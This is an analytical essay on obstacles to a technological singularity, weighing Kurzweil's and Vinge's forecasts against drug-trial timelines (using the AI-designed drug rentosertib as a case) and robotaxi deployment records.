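# Obstacles to the Singularity: development time, government regulation and unequal early access

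## The singularity and three obstacles to it

The Singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence makes technical change so fast that it transforms human life and makes the future impossible to foresee. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern form in 1993, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in 2005. Both predicted when it would happen. The subject is still under discussion, and in November Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) gathered opinions from six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers, including Kurzweil.

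These two forecasts are the best-known examples of a techno-optimist timeline, a dated forecast that expects a change as deep as electricity or industrialisation within years or a few decades. Some critics say that machines will never think. Others accept that machines may become very capable but dispute the dates. They point out that an invention needs years of work before it becomes a usable product, that governments restrict new technologies, and that businesses are slow to reorganise around them. They also object that the rich get new technologies first, sometimes long before the poor. Kurzweil replied to these objections in 2005, and his replies were specific enough to check.

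### Vinge's event and Kurzweil's period

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defined the Singularity by its cause, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He saw four ways to get there: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so, an interface so close that user and machine amount to one superhuman mind, or a biological improvement of the brain. He argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals solve problems at the pace of natural selection, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials on much faster hardware would outpace humans in the same way, and it could work on designing a still better mind. The statistician I. J. Good had described this repeated improvement in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion", and thought the first such machine would more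 likely than not be built by the end of the twentieth century.

In his abstract, Vinge predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had noticed that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like this for thirty years, so in the text Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the human era might be over within a month or two of its arrival, or even a day or two.

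He also wrote that the singularity might not happen if single neurons compute far more than most people assume, because hardware might then fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex machines, and performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. That leveling off has not happened. Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005.

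Kurzweil's own Singularity is slower, and it happens inside people. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his earlier book, Kurzweil (2005) defined it as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expected it to culminate in a merger of human thought with its machines. In his account, growth stays finite and smooth throughout. Replying to the writer Kevin Kelly in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past, and denied that it implies infinity.

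The obstacles are greater for Kurzweil's singularity than for Vinge's. Vinge's could happen in one laboratory, with no customers or permits. Kurzweil's requires people to put machines in their heads, so somebody has to develop a medical device, test it on patients, get it approved and make it cheap enough for ordinary buyers, all before the date he set.

### Where the year 2045 comes from

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil calculated the date of the Singularity from the computing power the world would buy each year. He took 10¹⁶ calculations per second as enough to imitate one human brain, and therefore about 10²⁶ as enough for ten billion. He expected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and that the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times as much money, so each year's new machines would add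 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all living human brains. Kurzweil did not consider this the Singularity, because it would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence. By the mid-2040s, he expected a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. He chose 2045 because a year's production would then come to 10³⁵, a billion times all human intelligence.

Kurzweil's calculation of the date uses only amounts of hardware and the money spent on it. He argued separately that the software would be ready, through reverse engineering of the brain. But the date does not allow for delays from trials, licensing, building factories or reluctant customers. He treats the date when the computing should exist as the date when it will have changed people.

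Even the hardware looks likely to arrive late on Kurzweil's later figures. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about thirty doublings, and his 2005 calculation allows about fifteen years for them, or one every six months. He expected the growth rate itself to keep rising. In 2024 he put the doubling time at about sixteen months, and at that pace thirty doublings take forty years. He had also offered a higher starting figure, 10²⁰ in the early 2030s, using specialised chips and borrowed idle computers, but reaching 10²⁶ from there at the 2024 pace still takes about twenty-seven years.

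Kurzweil has nonetheless kept his dates. In the 2024 book he repeats his 1999 forecast that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell its written conversation from a person's. He still expects the Singularity around 2045 and describes the world as "on schedule". *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report published by ma.hu in September, gives the same two dates as his current view. But the expansion of intelligence he predicts by 2045 has shrunk from a billionfold in 2005 to "many millions-fold" in 2024. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, though it is hard to see how they could be equal.

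Kurzweil's forecasting record is disputed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he scored his own forecasts at 86 percent in 2010, and some independent estimates were much lower. One clear miss is his forecast for nanobots, the tiny robots on which the merger depends. In 2005 he wrote that in the 2020s people would "routinely have nanobots in our bloodstream" to keep them healthy and sharpen their minds. Three years of the decade remain and nobody routinely has any. Kurzweil now expects to connect brains to the cloud in the 2030s, and *„Profetul” singularității*, an account of his views by the Romanian agency Mediafax, puts the nanobots in the same decade, which means the forecast slipped by about ten years over a nineteen-year period.

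A smaller failed prediction shows more clearly how this happens. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years a drug would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil objected that scientists had already done this in mice by blocking a gene that controls fat storage, and in his 2005 book he predicted a human version within five to ten years. No such drug had reached patients by 2015. Kurzweil was right that the biology worked in mice, but he badly underestimated how long it would take to turn that result into a drug for people.

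### Kurzweil's replies as claims

The 2005 book has a chapter of answers to critics, and three of its claims bear directly on the obstacles.

Kurzweil argues that regulation has had "no measurable effect" on the trends his book describes, though the summary at the head of the chapter says "little measurable effect", which is easier to defend. His main example is stem cells. When the American government restricted funding for research on embryonic cells, scientists continued with other methods, such as turning skin cells directly into other cell types. Harvard set up a major research centre, and California raised three billion dollars through a bond issue. He adds that most American crops were already genetically modified and that internet telephony was bypassing telephone regulations. Vinge had reached a similar conclusion, arguing that automation brings such a competitive advantage that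 a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Both men are discussing whether the most advanced technology keeps improving. Neither argument predicts when a treatment will reach a patient in a restrictive country, and Kurzweil concedes in the same passage that unnecessary restrictions, though temporary, can worsen the suffering of millions. A delay that harms millions is surely measurable, so his claim holds only if "trends" means the price and power of information technology. Even then, he chooses examples that favor his claim. Nuclear power, which he doesn't mention in the passage, would be a harder test, as would the laws that governments are now writing for AI.

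Kurzweil's better argument is that conservative social institutions have always slowed exponential growth, so the historical trend already reflects these obstacles, and anyone who extends the trend and then subtracts for them counts them twice. This is sound as long as institutions slow growth about as much as they did before. It fails if governments regulate more tightly as technology grows more powerful, or if progress has to move from a lightly regulated field such as microchips to medicine or transport. Kurzweil partly recognizes this problem. He answers the objection that energy and transport are stuck with their old infrastructure by saying that his exponential growth is specific to information processes. But he also calls drugs "essentially an information technology" and expects nanotechnology to overturn energy and transport anyway, so his prediction still covers most of the difficult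 industries.

The second claim is a response to the worry that the rich will keep the benefits to themselves. Kurzweil writes that an information technology starts out working badly at a price only an elite can pay. Then it works a little better and is merely expensive, then it works quite well and is inexpensive, and finally it works extremely well and is almost free. On this view, the rich mostly pay to try out the bad versions. For the claim to be true, the price must fall, and the early, expensive versions must also work poorly. A technology that worked superbly from the start and stayed expensive for a decade would be a counterexample. His examples are mobile phones and AIDS drugs, both of which now have a long enough history to judge. He admits that rich countries were slow to share the drugs and that millions died as a result, even though the price in poor countries was by then approaching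 a hundred dollars per patient per year.

The third claim comes with numbers. The lag from expensive early use to cheap and general use was about ten years in 2005. It would be five years by 2015 and two to three by 2025. Behind the forecast stands Kurzweil's view that the rate at which technical approaches replace one another doubles every decade, so that the lag halves:

lag in years = 10 × ½^((year − 2005) / 10)

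The rule, extended to 2045, gives a delay in access of seven and a half months. If it were right, unequal access would be a brief inconvenience by the time of the Singularity. Both of the dates he named have passed, so the rule can now be tested.

### More's surge and Sandberg's gap

Some of the most useful criticism came early, from people who wanted the Singularity to happen. The philosopher Max More, who looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, replied to Vinge in 1998 that Vinge's account makes two leaps. It assumes that human-level machines will quickly build superhuman ones, and that these will then remake the world in hours, days or a few weeks.

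More's objection to the leap to superintelligence was that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. Machines with the same intelligence would think faster, but a community of researchers can also divide up the thinking. The economist Robin Hanson added in the same year that people make the easiest improvements first, so becoming cleverer may get harder as fast as the engineers get better at it.

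More found the other leap even harder to believe, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would need plenty of money, and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than itself. Physical changes would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology came first. As the economy absorbed the superintelligence, the whole economy would speed up by a fraction, but the superintelligence would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around it. He cited office computers as evidence. Businesses had used them for decades, but productivity gains began to show only in the late 1990s, after businesses had redesigned their procedures.

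The point about experiments seems to me the strongest part of this, but

 the part about organisations depends on numbers. More pictured a few superintelligences among a great many slow companies. He allowed that millions of fast minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements, and machines able to run whole companies would have fewer slow partners to wait for. A cell culture, on the other hand, grows at its own speed whoever is watching it.

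Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who took part in the same exchange, argued that if technical change builds on itself and moves faster than knowledge spreads, differences between groups will grow, and that exponential growth will make them grow exponentially. People who get a useful technology early gain an advantage that helps them get the next one early too.

Kurzweil's own figures support this. If the speed of progress doubles every decade, as he holds, the gap between early and late users can be measured in years of progress at the pace of 2000. With a lag of ten years, late users in 2005 were about ten such years behind early ones. With a lag of five years in 2015 they would be twelve behind, and with two and a half in 2025, thirteen. The lag falls by three quarters, but the gap grows slightly. Had the lag stayed at ten years, the gap in 2025 would be about forty-one. A shorter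 lag therefore does not prove that the gap is smaller, because the gap depends on how much progress occurs during the lag.

Sandberg gave several reasons why the gap might not widen. Trade spreads technology, and an advanced group gains from having capable customers and partners. Scientists publish their results, so latecomers can skip the expensive steps. A product that only a few people can afford is often less profitable than one for a mass market. And new technologies need specialists from so many fields that a small group would struggle to get far ahead of everyone else. He recalled that Swedes had once called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear", but by 1998 it was no longer a mark of wealth. He also expected, however, that as access to information technology spread, the gap would come to depend on how well people could use it.

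### From invention to general use

Separating the steps that a technology goes through helps in estimating how far any of these obstacles pushes back a forecast date. Invention is the first demonstration that something can work. Product development makes it reliable, safe and affordable to make. Adoption is a particular person, company or country's decision to start using it. Diffusion is its spread through firms, households and countries once a usable product exists. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use much the same steps to argue that AI will spread like earlier technologies.

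Two measures go with these steps. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's first use anywhere and its first use by a given group or country. Intensity of use is how much a group uses the technology once it has it, and Sandberg's point about skill concerns this measure. A country can have a short adoption lag but still use the technology little for decades.

A forecast can then be too early in three ways. The capability may come later than predicted, as Hanson's argument about easy improvements would suggest. The capability may come on time but be used later, because companies have not yet reorganised or a regulator has not yet approved the product. Or some people may start using it on time and others much later. With such unequal access, the forecast date can be right for the first users but wrong for most people alive at the time.

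The obstacles do not match these delays one to one, because regulation alone can cause several of them. A ban on a line of research may delay the capability, a requirement for long trials delays its use, and a ban on a product at home delays it for that country's citizens while foreigners go ahead. The total delay is also shorter than the sum of the separate delays, because the steps overlap. Companies can prepare for a product before it is finished, and regulators can review the early results of a trial while it is still running. Slow adoption can eventually slow the capability as well, because developers often pay for the next invention out of sales of the last one and learn from customers what does not work.

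## Drugs designed with AI

Kurzweil called drugs "essentially an information technology", and part of drug development now fits that description. An AI model can pick the protein that a drug should act on and design a molecule to block it. Researchers still have to make the molecule, test it in animals and then in people, and wait for the results. Companies announce the dates of most of these steps, so we can see fairly easily where AI has saved time.

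Rentosertib is a well-documented example of a drug designed with AI. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine is developing it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Regulators have approved three drugs for the disease. According to *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, all three only slow it.

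### Rentosertib from target to Phase 3

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico chose the target. The company's software combined data on gene activity in patients' lung tissue with publications, grant applications and records of earlier trials, and ranked proteins by how promising they looked. The researchers had checked the method by training it on data from before a certain date and testing how well it predicted which targets the industry took up afterwards. They limited the search to proteins in the kinase family that a small molecule could reach and that few people had studied for this disease. TNIK ranked first. Cancer researchers knew it well, but nobody had tried it as a target in lung scarring.

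A second program designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. The first ones blocked the protein but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the chemists had to make and test improved versions. Insilico chose its candidate in December 2020. The company's own *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) reports that the work had taken just under 18 months and cost about $2.6 million. Insilico Medicine (2026) says this stage usually takes two and a half to four years, so AI saved between one and two and a half years.

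The rest of the schedule looks much more ordinary. The planned dates below come from *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

| Step | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | second half of 2019 to December 2020 | under 18 months |
| Safety tests in the laboratory and in animals | December 2020 to November 2021 | 11 months |
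| First human doses, Phase 1, preparation for Phase 2a | November 2021 to June 2023 | 19 months |
| Phase 2a | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 months |
| Interval before Phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 months |
| Phase 3: recruiting patients | September 2026 to November 2028 (planned) | 26 months |
| Phase 3: treating the last patient, first results | November 2028 to December 2029 (planned) | 13 months |
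| Preparing the application | December 2029 to March 2030 (planned) | 3 months |
| Regulator's review | March to September 2030 (planned) | 6 months |

Insilico dosed its first Phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026, according to the company's announcement that month, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which fits the company's planned date of September 2030. The whole path would then take about eleven years. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that AI helps a great deal until a candidate is chosen, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

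The 25 months between the last Phase 2a patient and the first Phase 3 patient were surprisingly long, given that Insilico had skipped a stage. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that the company would go to Phase 3 in China without the larger Phase 2b trial that usually comes first. It was also preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. Planning, fundraising and talks with regulators could all have taken up that time, and a better molecule would not have shortened any of them.

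The evidence behind rentosertib's move to Phase 3 is encouraging but limited. *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's account of the Phase 2a trial, reports that doctors at 22 sites in China enrolled 71 patients and randomly assigned them to one of four groups for 12 weeks. Three groups of 18 took 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day or 60 milligrams once a day, and 17 patients took a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting.

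The trial's main purpose was to check safety, and side effects were about as common in every group. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhea and low potassium among the rare side effects. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Patients on 60 milligrams once a day gained 98.4 millilitres on average (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while patients on placebo lost 20.3 (−116.1 to 75.6). The two intervals overlap. Two patients' readings had changed by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of treatment, five times the difference between the groups. The company repeated the analysis without those two patients.

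Twelve weeks is also a short trial for a disease that kills over years. AJMC reported that the investigators called for longer trials with more patients from around the world. Their Phase 3 trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, but it will take place in China. A separate American Phase 2a trial was still enrolling when the Chinese results came out. The 2030 date therefore applies to Chinese patients, and Americans will probably wait longer.

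### What each phase tests and how often drugs fail

*Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research from the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains the sequence of clinical trial phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug mostly to healthy volunteers to find out how much of it the body tolerates and how the body processes it. In Phase 2, they give it to patients, look for signs of benefit and settle on a dose. Phase 3 is a large comparison meant to prove a benefit, and its size and length also help researchers detect rarer side effects.

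The table below takes the usual lengths from Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* and the success rates from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which covers 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | Participants (FDA) | Usual length (Merck Manuals) | Share that succeed (Norstella) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | 1.5 years | 47% |
| Phase 2 | up to several hundred | 2 years | 28% |
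| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 3.5 years | 55% |

After Phase 3 the company files for approval, and 92 percent of drugs that get that far eventually reach the market. Multiplying the four rates gives 6.7 percent, or one drug in fifteen. The FDA's figures for the individual phases are quite different (about 70, 33 and 25 to 30 percent), but multiplying them gives nearly the same result.

AI seems to have improved the Phase 1 success rate. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that molecules from AI companies passed Phase 1 in 80 to 90 percent of cases but Phase 2 in only about 40 percent, which it considers normal. It attributes the difference to the fact that Phase 1 success depends mostly on the molecule's properties, which AI is good at designing. Phase 2 success depends on whether blocking the target helps patients, and the review says AI companies have not yet become better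 at predicting that. The sample was only about sixty molecules, and the Phase 1 advantage is disputed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites critics who point out that most AI companies work on familiar targets, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

Newer figures show the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a Phase 1 success rate of 75 percent for AI-assisted drugs at small companies, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs, but no difference in Phase 2. If the whole industry reached 75 percent in Phase 1 and nothing else changed, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7 to about 10.6 percent. About 60 percent more drugs would be approved from the same number entering Phase 1, though companies would also have to pay for more Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials. But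 none of those drugs would arrive any sooner, and Roland found that development times in 2025 were as long as at any point in the past decade.

The longer record of drug development fits poorly with Kurzweil's description of drugs as information technology. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold in six decades, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Drug development became exponentially more expensive over the same decades that computing became exponentially cheaper. Researchers call this trend Eroom's Law, after "Moore" spelled backwards.

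### Biology, recruitment, money and the regulator

Insilico's plan for Phase 3 makes it possible to judge more fairly how much of the 48 months between the first dose and approval is due to regulators, whom people often blame for the whole length of a trial.

Recruitment takes 26 months. With 320 patients and about 50 sites, each site has to find about one patient every four months. Eligible patients are hard to find because the disease is rare. Ren and colleagues cite an American estimate of about seven new cases a year per 100,000 people, and the trial accepts only patients over 40 with reduced lung volume. Insilico could open more sites, and doubling the number might in principle halve the recruitment time. But each site needs contracts, trained staff and supplies of the drug, so the speed of recruitment depends partly on money.

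The last patient to join must then take the drug for 52 weeks. This wait is mostly due to biology. Lungs scar slowly, and a benefit that fades after six months would be worth much less than one that lasts.

The need to raise money also causes less visible delays. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives an average of 10.8 years and $670.8 million, including the cost of failures and of capital, for the three phases of a cancer drug. A small company can rarely pay for all of this in advance, so it finishes one trial, shows the results to investors and then plans the next. Roland says development slowed in 2025 partly because of longer intervals between trials and slow enrollment.

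The regulator's review takes six of the 48 months, or about a twentieth of rentosertib's eleven-year timeline. In the United States, a standard review takes ten months and a priority review six, according to PlainTrial's *Understanding Clinical Trial Phases*. The FDA also has 30 days to examine a company's plans before human trials begin.

Regulators cause more delay than this indirectly, because they decide what counts as proof. If they accepted 26 weeks of data on rentosertib, for example, patients could have it half a year sooner. If they had accepted the Phase 2a results, it could have been on sale in 2025, on the evidence of 18 people who took the best dose for three months. But about 45 percent of drugs that enter Phase 3 fail there. Companies drop some of these for commercial reasons, but if regulators approved every drug after Phase 2, a large share of new medicines would be ineffective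 or harmful. Several drugs for lung scarring have failed in late trials in the past decade. Regulators that demand Phase 3 are responsible for some of the delay, though a careful doctor would want much of the same evidence even if the law didn't require it.

### How much a faster start speeds up the whole

The effect of speeding up one part of a process follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a share p of the total time becomes k times faster. That part now takes p/k of the old total, the rest still takes 1 − p, and the whole process speeds up by

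1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a drug takes thirteen years to develop, with five before human trials, seven in trials and one for the application and review. If AI removed the first five years entirely, k would be infinite and p/k would be zero. Development would still take eight years, so the speed-up would be 13/8, or about 1.6 times.

Insilico's actual improvement is smaller. Reaching a candidate usually takes about three and a quarter years, a quarter of the thirteen-year process. Insilico now averages about one and a quarter years, which is 2.6 times faster. The formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.18, which cuts the thirteen years to eleven. An AI that did the same work a thousand times faster would raise this only to 1.33. Removing the final year of application and review would speed up the original process by a factor of 1.08, while halving the time in trials would speed it up by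 a factor of about 1.4. Economists would call trials a weak link, a task that stays slow and so limits the output of the whole process.

The same limit applies to Kurzweil's date of 2045. If a brain implant or nanobot needs eight years of trials and review, as a drug does, developers would have to start testing it on people by about 2037, and the first version would have to succeed.

### More drugs at the same time

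Companies develop thousands of drugs at once. When this pipeline is running steadily, the number of approvals a year equals the number of drugs that enter trials each year multiplied by their success rate. If 1,000 drugs enter every year and 6.7 percent succeed, regulators approve 67 a year, whether the trials for each drug take four years or eight. If AI raised the number entering to 10,000 at the same success rate, and companies could find the money and the patients, approvals would rise to 670 a year, even if each drug took as long as before.

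AI-designed drugs are an important part of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the five to ten years after "powerful AI" exists. By this he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works for days without help and directs experiments through laboratory robots or human staff. He thought powerful AI could exist as early as 2026.

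Amodei argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people, so he infers that progress is limited by a shortage of talent. Many of the discoveries could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many AI systems could work on them in parallel.

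He concedes to sceptics that cells and animals grow at their own speed and that human experiments can take years. Biological data are often poor, and living systems are so complicated that more intelligence may not be enough to understand them. Laws and habits also slow progress. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so he doubts that even powerful AI could deliver a century of progress in one year.

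Amodei's forecast also depends heavily on the assumption that a drug will need only about a year from end to end. If AI made the number of good new drugs ten times larger overnight, and each took one year to reach patients, a decade would bring them one year of new drugs at the old rate and nine at ten times that rate. That is 91 years' worth of new medicines, well within his range. With a delay of eight years, the decade would bring eight years at the old rate and two at the faster one, or 28 years' worth, and patients would have noticed no change after the first five years. Developing more drugs in parallel can produce the progress he describes, but with trials as long as today's, most of it would arrive after his ten years.

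Long trials also limit learning. Amodei expects researchers to need "a few tries" at each problem. They could make several attempts in a decade if each took a year, but only one if each took eight. Running ten times as many trials would also take about ten times as many volunteers, who would be hard to find for diseases where a hospital sees three patients a year.

### Would better drugs make trials faster?

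Amodei thinks trials would become much quicker if drugs were better. He argues that most trials are slow because researchers have to measure small benefits against real side effects, as with a cancer drug that adds a few months of life. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that trials might take one year.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a 2026 essay for the magazine Asimov Press, Teslo answers that he has confused a trial's chance of success with the time it takes to run. Better drugs would raise the chance of success, but the time depends on finding patients, shipping supplies, satisfying regulators and waiting for the body to respond.

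Her best example is osteoporosis, a bone disease that mainly affects women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and about 84 percent of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, against 58 percent for all diseases. Even so, the trials take three to five years, enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Fractures are rare even among people at high risk, so researchers have to wait until enough of them happen. Only two new osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage trials.

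Amodei is right about part of this, because the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size. If rentosertib worked twice as well as Insilico assumed when it chose 320 patients, about 80 would be enough. At the planned rate of twelve a month, recruitment would take about seven months instead of the 26 Insilico has allowed, and approval would come after about 29 months instead of 48. Insilico would still need the year of treatment and the review, and it would still have to look for side effects. If 40 of the 80 patients took the drug, the chance of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects one patient in a hundred would be only one in three.

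So a very good drug might save a year and a half in a trial like this one, but that would not cut the total to a year. The gap is widest for ageing, where hopes are highest. Zhavoronkov would like to use rentosertib against ageing itself, and Amodei expects human lifespans to double. Teslo points out that showing an effect on mortality would require following many people for decades. Amodei acknowledges this and says the most important thing missing may be a reliable biological measure of ageing that researchers could check much sooner.

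### Why Covid-19 vaccines were so fast

Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 as an example of a fast trial. Regulators cleared them in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. The vaccines show that a large trial need not take years, but several of the reasons for their speed apply to few other products.

Companies saved time by overlapping phases and making doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked, according to IntuitionLabs, a vendor of AI software. Any developer with enough money could do this, but most don't because nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, and the early spending would be lost. In 2020, governments carried much of that risk by ordering hundreds of millions of doses in advance.

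The pandemic itself also sped up the trial. Pfizer and BioNTech started their main trial in late July 2020 and recruited about 43,000 people by mid-November, when almost everyone had heard of the disease and many wanted protection. By then 170 participants had fallen ill, 162 of them in the placebo group. The infection was so common, and caused illness so quickly, that the trial gave a clear answer within four months. If it had spread at a tenth of the rate, the same number of cases would have taken about ten times as long to appear. The vaccine was also extremely effective, which supports Amodei's point about large benefits.

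Scientists had also done much of the slow work already, during decades of mRNA research. Amodei complains that a lack of support held that research back for years. The nine months covered only the last stage of a long project. Rentosertib's developers can copy the overlapping stages and the early manufacturing, but they can't make lungs scar faster or recruit 43,000 patients with a rare disease.

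### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have started to change their procedures. The FDA has issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications, and Roland reports that it is modernizing its own use of the technology. Japan's drug agency has appointed a chief AI technology officer and published a plan for using AI in its work. In June 2025 the FDA also announced a priority voucher for selected drugs, with a target of reviewing them in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. But for a drug that takes thirteen years, this saves less than one year, so the whole process speeds up by only about 7 percent.

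Changing the trials themselves could save more time. Teslo recommends Australia's system for early trials, in which an ethics committee examines the plan and researchers only have to notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trial. In the United States, both a review board and the FDA examine the plan first. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian sites begin dosing about twice as fast. This is weak evidence, but Insilico did give rentosertib to its first eight volunteers in Australia. Faster early trials would also give AI developers more of the human data they need to predict whether a target is good, since AI-designed drugs still fail on this point as often as others.

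Her other proposal is to let more companies prove a benefit with a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. In osteoporosis trials, researchers could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. According to Teslo, getting the FDA to accept this took twelve years, mainly because companies kept their trial data to themselves, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the approval route was long and unclear. AI might help find such measurements, but it cannot make rival companies share their data.

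A drug can improve a surrogate measurement without helping the patient, but the use of surrogates can have a large effect on which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment than solid tumors. The FDA accepts surrogates in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumors. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises research spending on it by 7 to 23 percent.

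## Self-driving cars

A self-driving car is an ordinary vehicle with sensors, computers and a lot of software, so Kurzweil's argument about information technology should apply to it better than to a drug. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that by 2009 drivers on long-distance highways could let sensors in the road guide their cars. Paid rides with nobody at the wheel began in 2020 in the suburbs of one American city.

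### From desert races to paid rides

DARPA, the American military's research agency, organised three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, fifteen vehicles set off on a course of about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert, and the best travelled just over seven. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course, and a team from Stanford University won. In November 2007, DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base, with traffic rules and other moving cars, and six of eleven teams finished. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 started its own project, which later became Waymo.

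Such fast progress made early dates look reasonable, and companies announced many of them.

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people riding within five years | Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service in 2021 | Ford's driverless unit closed in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Service in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began paid driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 |
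| Zoox, 2018 | Service in 2020 | Paid rides began in Las Vegas in August 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Rides began in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

The companies that delivered a service at all were three to six years late. Musk's million is still a long way off.

### Fleets in late 2026

Waymo is well ahead in the United States. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet by city. Tesla's vehicle count comes from the Texas state register, as reported in Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*, and its mileage comes from Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The two Chinese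 companies' 2026 figures come from their third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) and Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

| Company | Cities | Vehicles | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 | over 3,600 (September) | over 500,000 paid rides a week |
| Tesla | 8 | 1,556 registered in Texas | 10 million miles in total |
| Baidu's Apollo Go | 30 worldwide, some only for testing | hundreds (April) | over 250,000 rides a week in October 2025; 34 million km in the third quarter of 2026 |
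| Pony AI | 20 planned by the end of 2026 | 2,768 | robotaxi revenue up 165 percent in a year |

These numbers are hard to compare. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a car on the Texas register may not be carrying riders. Waymo had 1,321 cars registered there in November, but Bloomberg's September estimates for Waymo's four Texas cities add up to about 500. Kothari adds that Tesla's ten million miles may include trips with an employee on board.

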